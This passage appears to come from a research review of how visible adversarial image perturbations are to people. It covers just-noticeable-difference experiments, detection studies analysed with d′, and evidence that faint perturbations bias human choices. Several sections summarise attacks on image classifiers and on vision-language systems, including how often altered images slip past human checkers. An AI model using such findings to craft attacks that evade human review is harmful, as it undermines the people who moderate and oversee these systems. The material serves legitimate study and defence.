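| Change to the panda photograph | Values changed | Median JND, grey levels per changed value | ℓ2 norm at the JND (0–255 scale) |
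| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red value of 288 random pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 976 |
| All colours of 96 random pixels | 288 | 31 | 526 |
| All colours of a 101 × 101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 |
| Whole picture, towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 |
| One-step attack on Inception v3 | nearly all | 4 | about 2,070 |

The first two rows rule out every pixel norm as a measure of how visible a change is. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. If 288 values each change by a, the p-norm is a × 288^(1/p), wherever those values are in the picture. If a p-norm determined visibility, any two changes to 288 values would therefore become visible at the same a. On the panda, people needed a change of 57.5 grey levels to notice it when only red values changed, but 31 when all three colours changed in fewer pixels. On the cat, they needed 62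 grey levels for 288 scattered red values but only 37 for 288 red values around the eyes, where people tend to look. Both differences remain significant at the 1% level after correcting for the nine tests in the longer account.

A change to more of the picture can be harder to see. Participants noticed a changed square on the panda at 6 grey levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At equal strength, the whole-picture change is larger under every p-norm except ℓ∞, under which the two are equal. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square was easier to see because its edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

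For the macaw image, the shift towards mid-grey had to be more than four times as large as the projected gradient descent attack before people noticed it. Both changes cover the whole image. The median ℓ2 norm at the JND was 4,402 for the shift and 1,049 for the attack (0–255 scale). Dividing by 518, the square root of the number of values in the image (268,203), gives about 8.5 and 2.0 grey levels per value.

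Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations of Restricted ImageNet were also about 2 grey levels per value, if spread evenly. If the macaw is typical, those perturbations were close to the point where someone comparing the image with the original begins to see them. "Nearly indistinguishable" would then be a fair description, but "imperceptible" would be too strong.

### The condition number

To express the mismatch as a single number, Sen and colleagues define the condition number of a distance measure d:

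κ(d) = (largest distance from the original to a just noticeable image) / (smallest such distance)

The maximum and minimum are over directions, and a perfect measure would score 1. Besides pixel norms, Sen and colleagues tested three other kinds of measure. Earth mover's distance is the least "work" needed to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure within small windows, and they used 1 − SSIM as the distance. Network features are the 2,048 numbers in Inception v3's last hidden layer. With the give-ups dropped, the condition numbers were:

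| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (ℓ2 distance) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, was 73,853 for the panda and 46,460 for the cat. The published figure for the macaw is 499,559, which probably contains an extra digit, because the macaw's other results imply 49,559.

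The panda's ℓ2 ratio of 142.6 is the largest distance divided by the smallest. The largest is 4,920, for the whole picture, so the smallest must be 34.5, the threshold for a single red value. That threshold is suspiciously low, because it would mean that people noticed a smaller change in one value than in 288 values, which took 57.5 grey levels. About half the participants gave up on single values, and some of the others may have reported a change they only imagined.

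Without the single-value directions, the panda's ℓ2 ratio is still at least 4,920 / 526, or 9.4. The ℓ∞ ratio hardly depends on them, since the 57.5 grey levels for scattered red values is already 14 times the 4 for the attack. Sen and colleagues point out that testing ten directions underestimates the true condition number, which covers every possible direction. Measurement noise inflates a ratio of extremes, but it would not account for a factor of 9 or 14.

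The condition number is less useful for ranking the measures, because it depends on their scale. Squaring the ℓ2 norm would leave the order of all images unchanged but raise the panda's condition number from 142.6 to about 20,300. For small changes, 1 − SSIM grows roughly with the square of the perturbation. Its condition number for the panda is 27,913, about two hundred times that of the ℓ2 norm, but the square root is 167, so the two measures did about equally badly on that image.

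The 3-norm did comparatively well because it is a compromise between the ℓ2 norm, which gives too much weight to the number of values changed, and the ℓ∞ norm, which gives it none. In the longer account, Sen and colleagues also compared how widely each measure varied across all the just noticeable images, and the 3-norm again did best. They do not recommend it as a model of vision. When they used first quartiles, the 3-norm's condition number ranged from 5.7 for the macaw to 20.3 for the panda.

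Distance between network features was a poor measure of visibility. At the just-noticeable difference (JND) for the macaw image, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. An attack is built to change the network's output, so it changes the features a lot before people see anything. A defender who measured visibility with the same network would greatly overestimate how visible the attack was.

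### Unseen changes outside the budget, visible changes inside it

A threat model that limits the attacker to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can allow changes that people notice and exclude changes that they don't, and Sen and colleagues give an example of each.

The change to the cat image covered an 8 × 12 rectangle in the centre, about 0.1% of the picture. The median participant did not notice it until it reached 35 grey levels, but Inception v3 labelled the image "lynx" once it reached 20. Between 20 and 34 grey levels, the attack succeeds and most people miss it. The budget of 8 grey levels excludes changes this large, so a defence designed and tested within that budget has not been shown to work against them.

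The budget has the opposite error on the panda. The median participant noticed the one-step attack at 4 grey levels, and the budget allows perturbations twice that large. The famous panda attack, at less than one grey level, was far below that threshold. Changing the budget cannot correct both errors, because excluding visible attacks on the panda would require an ℓ∞ limit below 4 grey levels, which would exclude even more of the unseen changes to the cat.

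The panda and macaw results also cast doubt on the assumption that people cannot see changes to non-robust features. Both attacks followed the gradients of a standard model, so they probably worked mainly through these features. Participants noticed the changes at between 2 and 4 grey levels per value, well within a limit that many papers use.

These participants, however, had the advantage of knowing that something would change, watching the change grow, and being able to return to the original at any time. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* notes that several earlier studies of vision gave observers a similar advantage. Thresholds would probably be higher if people could not see the original, which is why other experimenters, as in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), ask people to judge whether an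 image has been altered. Three photographs are also too few to establish a typical threshold, although one clear counterexample can refute a proposed measure.

### Why the pattern matters

Vision scientists had measured how visibility depends on pattern long before adversarial attacks on neural networks existed. They typically use a patch of blurred light and dark stripes on a plain background. The spatial frequency of the stripes is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the observer's field of view. The contrast sensitivity function gives the faintest contrast that an average observer can detect at each frequency. Sensitivity peaks at 2 to 4 cycles per degree and falls at lower and higher frequencies (Hammou, Cai et al., 2025, *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*).

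On a screen that shows 60 pixels per degree, which is typical for watching television, people are most sensitive to stripes that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. A chequerboard of single pixels repeats every 2 pixels, or 30 cycles per degree, and is much harder to see. If the viewer moves to half the distance, each pixel covers twice the angle and the chequerboard drops to 15 cycles per degree. The same change to an image can therefore be above the JND for one person and below it for another.

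Hammou and colleagues scored 34 image and video quality measures by how closely their output followed multiples of the human threshold, with 1 as a perfect match. A measure based on squared pixel differences, and so equivalent to the ℓ2 norm of the brightness changes, responds equally to all spatial frequencies and scored 0.428. SSIM scored only 0.062 because it gives too much weight to fine detail. The best score, 0.89, went to a measure built on the same model of contrast sensitivity that served as the reference, so the score is not independent evidence that the measure matches human perception.

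Texture can also hide a change. A pattern that is visible on a plain background may disappear against fur or leaves, an effect known as contrast masking. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target when the surrounding mask had 40% contrast than when it had 15%. Masking also depends on how similar the two patterns are. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* reports that noise hid edges most effectively when its spatial frequencies were similar to theirs. Pixel norms don't account for masking because they use only the difference between the images. Hammou and colleagues found that SSIM also barely reflected masking, while some distances computed from trained networks captured it well.

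These effects may explain the macaw example. The shift towards mid-grey changes broad areas evenly, and people are relatively insensitive to such low spatial frequencies. The shift also follows the photograph's light and dark areas, so the photograph should mask it. The attack adds its own pattern, which can be visible wherever the background is smooth.

But the explanation is incomplete. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) cites evidence that adversarial perturbations generally have most of their power at high spatial frequencies, where people are also insensitive. People may have noticed the attack because of its weaker components, near the frequencies they are most sensitive to. Sen and colleagues' data can't show whether this happened, because participants used their own screens at unknown distances.

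Contrast sensitivity also describes only faint patterns. Well above the threshold, people perceive contrast as roughly equal across spatial frequencies, so two perturbations with very different JNDs may look about equally strong once both are easy to see. None of the 34 measures reproduced this levelling of perceived contrast.

### Distortions chosen by a model

Sen and colleagues chose most of their directions by hand. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, instead used models to calculate which changes people should find easiest and hardest to see, and then measured the thresholds. If f turns an image into a list of model responses, its Jacobian ∂f/∂x records how much each response moves when each pixel value changes. With equal random noise assumed in every response, the model's sensitivity to small changes is summarised by the matrix

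J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

For a given ℓ2 norm, a change along the eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue moves the responses most, and a change along the one with the smallest eigenvalue moves them least. Berardino and colleagues call these eigen-distortions. The model predicts that the threshold for noticing a distortion is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, the distortion with the smallest eigenvalue should have to be ten times as large as the other before people notice it.

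The experimenters showed observers an original photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and asked which looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength at which an observer chose correctly 75% of the time. This forced-choice method is stricter than adjustment because observers cannot lower their threshold by being quick to report a change. Each distortion took 120 trials, so the experiment covered only six photographs. Ten observers took part for one set of models and 19 for another.

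A good model should produce one distortion that people see easily and another that they hardly see. The score was the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds. A score of 2, for example, would mean that people needed about 7.4 times as much of the less visible distortion to notice it.

Berardino and colleagues first tested six layers of VGG-16, a standard network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers predicted human thresholds better than its later ones. The distortions that changed the later layers most were generally easier to see than the early layers' equivalents, but so were the distortions that the later layers predicted would be hardest to see. The later layers apparently responded little to some changes that people notice. Attacks follow the gradient of the network's final output, which depends on these later layers, so an attack's effect on the output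 is probably a poor guide to how visible it is.

A measure trained on human ratings of common distortions can predict new ratings well and still fail on distortions computed from the measure itself, which are the kind an attacker would use. A four-layer network with 436,908 parameters, trained on people's ratings of distorted images, achieved a correlation of 0.86 with ratings it had not seen. A model of early visual processing with only 12 parameters achieved 0.82, but it predicted the thresholds for its eigen-distortions much better. The small model divides its responses by the local brightness and contrast, a form of gain control that reduces the effect of a pattern on a busy background, as masking does. All three models with gain control did better than every layer of VGG-16.

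### Standard and robust guide models

No published experiment appears to have compared JNDs for perturbations from standard and robust guide models at equal norm. Sen and colleagues attacked only a standard model, and the eigen-distortion experiment used a standard VGG-16. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compares both kinds of model across a range of budgets, but it measures which category people name, not whether they notice a change.

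In the closest work, *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues extended the eigen-distortion method to find the pair of distortions on which a group of models disagree most. When the group contained standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the distortions separated the models by training rather than architecture. Most layers of the standard versions were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained versions were more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges. Feather and colleagues suggest measuring human thresholds for such distortions but did not do so.

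Vision science does not give a clear prediction for that experiment. Smooth patches and shading have more of their contrast at low and middle spatial frequencies, so people might notice them at a smaller norm than fine noise. If so, perturbations from robust guide models would be easier to detect, as the common assumption implies. But shading that follows an object's edges lies where masking is strong, and it may look like a natural part of the photograph. Observers who saw only the altered image might then miss it, even if they would notice it at a small norm when switching between the original and altered versions.

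## Whether people can tell attacked images from clean ones

In studies of just noticeable differences, observers could look back at the original image, but people who check pictures for a living usually cannot. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran a test closer to that situation in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online service for research studies, showed each person 50 bird photographs, and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed.

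### A survey with bird photographs

Participants first saw two example pairs, each with an unaltered photograph and an attacked one. The attack in the first pair had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the one in the second had a budget of 1/255, to warn them that the task could be hard. The 50 test photographs were ten pictures in five versions each, one unaltered and four attacked with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They measured 224 × 224 pixels and came from CUB-200-2011, a collection covering 200 bird species. One version of the survey used attacks on a ResNet50 network and the other used attacks on a DenseNet121.

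The table shows the survey results alongside the accuracy of two ResNet50 networks on the same bird collection. The accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| ℓ∞ budget | How people did | Accuracy, standard ResNet50 | Accuracy, adversarially trained ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unaltered) | False-alarm rate plotted, no figure in the text | 73.72% | 34.63% |
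| 1/255 | Almost always missed the change | 0.15% | 27.79% |
| 2/255 | Did poorly | 0.00% | 22.19% |
| 4/255 | Flagged most images | 0.00% | 13.37% |
| 8/255 | Flagged over 80% | 0.00% | 4.59% |

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks with small budgets are more dangerous, and that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to people to count as successful. The first conclusion follows for standard networks, which fail almost completely at a budget that people miss. The second depends on someone looking at each image and suspecting an attack, as the participants did. An automatic photo-sorting system has no such observer, and the adversarially trained network still lost most of its remaining accuracy between 2/255 and 8/255.

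Two features of the design make the detection rates hard to generalize to other settings. Four out of five images were attacked, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. Participants also saw all five versions of every picture, so they could compare a grainy copy with their memory of a cleaner one. How much that 80% baseline matters depends mainly on how often the same participants called unaltered photographs "perturbed".

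### Separating sensitivity from caution

Someone who calls every picture altered will detect every attack. Psychologists therefore record two rates. The hit rate is the share of altered images that observers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they call altered. A common measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

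Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that each picture gives the observer a stronger or weaker impression of having been altered, and that the impressions from clean and attacked pictures form two bell curves of equal width. The observer answers "altered" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, which is 0 for an observer who is only guessing.

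An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has a d′ of about 1, as does an observer with rates of 50% and 16%. They see the changes equally well, but the second needs a stronger impression before answering "altered". This tendency to favour one answer is called response bias. It is separate from choice bias towards the attacker's target class.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested whether people could spot images altered by M-Attack-V2, their attack on systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 unaltered images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% of the attacked images and 6.9% of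 the clean ones.

d′ is −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 at 16/255 and −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 at 8/255. Participants' caution about flagging images accounts for much of the 58% of attacked images that pass the human check at 16/255, a figure Zhao and colleagues stress. An observer with the same d′ and no bias towards either answer would flag about 82% of the attacked images and 18% of the clean ones at 16/255, and about 67% and 33% at 8/255. A moderator willing to accept more false alarms could therefore catch many of the attacks that these participants let through.

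These values are approximate. When the false-alarm rate is close to zero, small changes in it have a large effect on d′. If the 2% false-alarm rate had been 1% or 4%, the d′ of 1.85 would have been 2.12 or 1.55. The published rates are also averages over ten groups of participants, and pooling cautious and less cautious people tends to lower d′.

Redgrave and Czajka give no false-alarm figure in their text, so their d′ can only be estimated as a range. With a hit rate of 80% at 8/255, it would be 2.12 if participants flagged 10% of the clean photographs and 0.84 if they flagged half. The second case is unlikely because participants almost always missed the change at 1/255. They were calling most of those images clean, and would hardly have flagged the unaltered versions more often. Their d′ at 8/255 would fall to the 0.88 of the M-Attack-V2 study only if they had flagged about 48% of the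 clean photographs. The gap between the two studies' hit rates at this budget, over 80% and 27.4%, therefore probably reflects a difference in how visible the changes were under each study's conditions, as well as a difference in how readily participants flagged images.

A third study shows how two attacks with the same detection rate can differ in d′. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) showed eight people images from four attacks mixed with clean images, one at a time, and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants called 8.5% of the clean images modified.

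| Study | Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| Shaar and colleagues | DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| Shaar and colleagues | GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| Shaar and colleagues | LTA, their own attack | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
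| Shaar and colleagues | P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |

People flagged images from DiffAttack and the stronger version of M-Attack-V2 almost equally often, but they were better at telling the M-Attack-V2 images from clean ones because they raised fewer false alarms.

### Why one budget gives many detection rates

An ℓ∞ budget does not determine how much of the limit an attack uses on average or what pattern the changes form. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told the participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. The last column gives the average change per colour value in the paper's main tests, converted to grey levels.

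| Attack | Images picked as perturbed | Average change per value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 grey levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 grey levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 grey levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 grey levels |

These percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. Everyone had to pick half of the images, so the four percentages average 50% no matter how visible the changes were. Adding a fifth, very obvious attack would have lowered the other four percentages.

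The two attacks whose images people picked least often also changed the images least, so part of the ranking reflects how much of the budget each attack used. Size cannot explain all of the ranking, because SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack, yet people picked its images far less often. The rest presumably comes from the pattern of the changes, as it did for just noticeable differences.

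The evidence doesn't clearly show which patterns are hardest to notice. Shaar and colleagues found that LTA concentrates its changes at low spatial frequencies and on the main object, where they might pass for part of the scene. Participants flagged its images about as often as those from GI-FGSM, whose changes look more like fine texture. But LTA penalises changes beyond 16/255 without forbidding them, and the paper's reported image error for LTA corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels. An attack labelled "16/255" can therefore exceed that limit over much of the picture.

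How well people detect attacks also depends on the content of the image. *Hide and Seek* (2022) compared how well people spot many kinds of attack, including backdoor triggers, which are marks that an attacker has trained a network to respond to. People detected most attacks at high rates in pictures with a simple foreground and a clean background, such as synthetic digits. Many bird photographs have sky, water or blurred leaves behind the bird, which may have helped the participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey.

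People learn what to look for, and how strong to expect it to be, from the examples they see beforehand. Redgrave and Czajka showed both a strong and a weak attack, while Zhao and colleagues mention no examples. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), workers saw an example attacked at a strength of 50, on the paper's own scale, before judging faces attacked at 10 to 18. An example that strong could lead people to accept fainter changes as normal. For one attack, the workers' majority verdict was correct on 47% of the images at strengths 10 and 12, and on 64% at strength 16. Workers could also answer that they could not tell, which would never have counted as correct because the experimenters compared each majority answer with the truth. An accuracy below 50% therefore does not mean that people did worse than guessing.

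Detection rates also depend on the instructions. People flagged 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images at 16/255 when they judged each picture separately, and 32% when they had to pick half of a mixed set. Participants in every study described here were told to look for alterations, and people who have not been warned would probably notice fewer.

*Hide and Seek* gives the clearest figures for the effect of having a comparison image. The average detection rate was 75.9% with images side by side and 62.2% in a follow-up without the comparison, where rates for individual attacks ranged from 17.8% to 99.1%. Results also depend on what people are asked, so a side-by-side display does not guarantee a high score. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people saw the original image beside the attacked one and graded the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying)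 or 3 (annoying). The average grade stayed below 2 for attack budgets of 1 to 8 grey levels. However, an average of 1.8, for example, could come from a group in which most people saw the change but were not annoyed by it.

The same study left out budgets below one grey level, because a display rounds such changes away. Online experimenters control few of the other differences between screens, such as brightness, resolution and how large the browser draws the picture. The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap at 8/255 comes from the photographs, the patterns or the task.

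### What a sound test needs

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure in *SCOOTER* for testing whether people notice an attack. They designed it for unrestricted attacks, which recolour or redraw parts of an image with no limit on how much the pixels change, so attackers cannot cite a small norm as evidence that nobody will notice. Most of the procedure would work equally well for attacks with such a limit.

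The first step is to exclude people who cannot do the task or are not trying. Prolific filters out people who report colour blindness or poor English. The remaining volunteers must read five colour-vision plates without a mistake and find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass rate 106 images: 50 unaltered photographs, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks. Three checks are photographs so badly degraded that anyone paying attention would call them modified, and the other three have a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues discard anyone who fails two or more. In their own experiments, they invited 599 people and kept 346. Many who failed the colour-vision test seemed careless rather than colour-blind, because they did not choose the no-digit option for a plate without a digit.

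Each participant sees a random selection of images, so few people see both the original and the attacked version of the same picture. They rate each image on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this scale distinguishes a faint suspicion from complete certainty.

To choose a sample size, Fazlija and colleagues drew millions of smaller groups at random from the participants in their first three experiments. Groups of 50 gave average ratings close to those of the full samples. The researchers recommend 50 usable participants per attack, at a total cost of about £215.

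To claim that people cannot tell attacked images from real ones, researchers need an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than some tolerance. An ordinary significance test is not enough, because a very small study will often have too little data to find a significant difference even if one exists. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 points on their scale. They run two one-sided tests, one against a gap below −0.2 and one against a gap above +0.2, and accept equivalence only if they can reject both. Their statistical model accounts for different people having rated different images.

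They applied the procedure to six attacks from a field in which researchers had claimed that people would not notice the changes. Three of the attacks alter colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Method | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
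| SemAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and the ratings leave little doubt that people noticed the changes. A study can also fail this test just because it is small, but here the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance, and the p-value for a gap above +0.2 was 1.000 for every attack.

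Ratings of the unaltered photographs were near 1 in four of the experiments but fell to 0.59 when the photographs were mixed with AdvPP images and 0.72 with ACA images. When attacks are harder to spot, people begin to suspect real pictures. This also happened in the M-Attack-V2 study, where false alarms rose from 2% to 6.9% at the smaller budget. The unaltered ratings varied by 0.44 points between experiments, about twice the tolerance. This variation does not affect these six verdicts, but it could affect the verdict on an attack that came close to passing, so each attack needs its own clean images as a control.

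Fazlija and colleagues also looked for a cheaper substitute for human raters. NCF got the best combined score on eight automatic measures of image quality, although people found it the most obvious of the six attacks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rated most images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 29% of the AdvPP images.

The procedure is a useful standard for judging the other studies, although participants used their own screens, had a median age of 29, and were disproportionately South African. The bird survey had far more than 50 participants, but its paper reports no attention checks or equivalence test, so the finding that people "almost always missed" the change at 1/255 does not demonstrate that they cannot see it. Zhao and colleagues report false alarms but not the number of people in each of their ten groups.

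The *Latent Transfer Attack* study is much weaker evidence because it had only eight participants. Showing each person more images would not solve this problem, because people differ in eyesight, screens and caution. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of eight people would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, compared with about 6 points for 50 people. With a margin that wide, the difference between DiffAttack at 43% and the other three attacks at over 80% would probably still hold, but the ranking of the other three would not. Shaar and colleagues call the result "a directional signal rather than a definitive perceptual evaluation".

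### Which features the attacks changed

None of these studies measured which features its perturbations altered, so the guide model is again the best clue. Redgrave and Czajka name the two network designs they attacked in the survey. However, they had trained each in several ways, with and without adversarial training, and do not say which versions they used. If the guide models were standard, the survey is another case of people noticing changes made mainly to non-robust features. If they were adversarially trained, the detection rates fit the usual assumption about robust features.

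The guide models for M-Attack-V2 and LTA were ordinary networks, with no mention of adversarial training, so those attacks probably worked mainly through non-robust features. People could still tell the attacked images from clean ones, with d′ between 0.88 and 2.25.

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and participants noticed all six attacks. This is consistent with the idea that people must notice changes to robust features, but the ratings cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the size of the changes. The attacks had no pixel budget, so they may have reversed features that are robust only within 4/255. The study also had no matching set of images made to fool a standard network, and the experimenters suggest that the robust model may have forced the attacks to make more obtrusive changes than usual.

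The best evidence that a robust model can guide a faint change comes from neuroscience. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They then used the fitted model to compute image perturbations that would change the responses of particular recording sites. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1 (0–1 scale) changed the responses measurably. This norm is smaller than that of changing a single pixel from black to white, and they describe it as "a barely noticeable change for humans".

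This result casts doubt on whether a change must be conspicuous to affect the features a robust model uses. It is inconclusive because the attack targeted the response of a recording site rather than a label, so nobody knows whether it altered a feature that helps identify the object. Some people may also notice changes described as "barely noticeable."

A direct test would show people the same photographs attacked once through a standard guide model and once through a robust one, with perturbations of equal norm. Clean images would be mixed in so that the experimenters could calculate d′ for each attack. Participants would also need to say what each picture shows. Those in the bird survey, the M-Attack-V2 study and the SCOOTER experiments judged only whether an image had been altered.

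## Faint perturbations that bias human choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked people what adversarially altered images showed, not whether the images had been altered. The alterations were strong enough to see, but the images appeared too briefly for people to examine them carefully.

### Strong attacks at a glance

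Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on the tendency of attacks to transfer from one network to another. They combined ten ImageNet networks into one guide model by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each class. If one of two networks gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 but the geometric mean is only 0.03, so an attack succeeds only if every network gives the target a fairly high probability. They also put a "retinal layer" in front of the networks, which blurs an image increasingly towards its edges, roughly as human vision does when looking at the centre.

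The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns to limit any further processing of it. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "dog" or "cat". There were four kinds of image:

- an unaltered photograph of a dog or cat
- the same photograph perturbed towards the other label, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255
- the photograph with that perturbation turned upside down before being added
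- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255

A flipped perturbation has the same size and values as the original, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. It has little effect on how networks classify the image. Two networks that were not used to compute the attacks classified 85% to 95% of the images with flipped perturbations correctly, compared with 6% to 17% of those with the original perturbations.

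Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many participants did worse on the attacked images than on the controls. If the attacks had no effect, about half should have done worse.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate on attacked than on unaltered images | Less accurate on attacked than on flipped images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog or cat | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
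| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included several of the same researchers, later reported the same data as Experiment 1 in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimated that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points relative to the flipped images (95% confidence interval). The two publications therefore count as one experiment, not as a result and its replication.

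Even with this control, more errors do not prove that the attack biases choices, because it might hide a more important part of the animal than its flipped version does. The aeroplane images avoid this problem because neither answer is correct. Participants chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs of labels. The bias was statistically significant in their faster responses but not in the slowest third.

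Elsayed and colleagues write that people with unlimited time generally still named the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues later had 50 people classify the dog and cat images without a time limit. The participants got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong and 8.9% of the flipped ones. This 4.6-point gap is within the range found for brief exposures, so the effect may not require a short glimpse. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations covering important details.

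### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

A budget of 32/255 is larger than most attacks use. To test smaller budgets, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Because both showed the same object, the object could not favour either answer, so even a faint influence from the perturbation could show up in the choices.

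The ℓ∞ budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The guide model combined six ImageNet networks. The attack had to work even when the image was rotated, resized or shifted, because online participants would view it on different screens. Each person completed 96 test trials, plus eight trials with an obvious answer to screen out people who were not paying attention.

| Experiment | Photograph | Versions compared when the question was about cats | Participants | Average bias, all budgets (95% confidence interval) |
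| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed towards "cat" or away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points above 50% |
| 3 | Another object | Perturbed towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points above 50% |
| 4 | Another object | Perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points above 50% |

At a budget of 2 grey levels, 52% of participants' choices in Experiment 4 were the ones the attack favoured. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 53%. The effect was also statistically significant at this budget in Experiments 2 and 3. Cohen's d, which measures the effect relative to the variation between participants, was 0.18 and 0.20 in those experiments and 0.18 in Experiment 4, so the bias was probably about 2 percentage points in Experiments 2 and 3 too.

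The bias grew with the budget. In Experiment 4, it averaged about 6 points overall and 2 points at the smallest budget, which implies an average of about 7 points at the other three if each budget had the same number of trials. Even with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, people's choices were far closer to chance than to a network's choices.

Each experiment has a weakness that another addresses. In Experiment 2, an attack could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. Mirroring the perturbation in Experiment 3 preserves its size and most of its statistics, but the attacked version might still look more distorted. A control study found that it did, although Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not explain people's choices.

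Experiment 4 has the most convincing control. The same pair of pictures appeared with two different questions, and people's answers depended on which question they got. Someone who just picked the sharper or less damaged picture would choose the same one whether asked about cats or trucks, so such preferences would cancel out. The drawback is that a person comparing two pictures of an omelette has no natural standard for deciding which is more like a cat.

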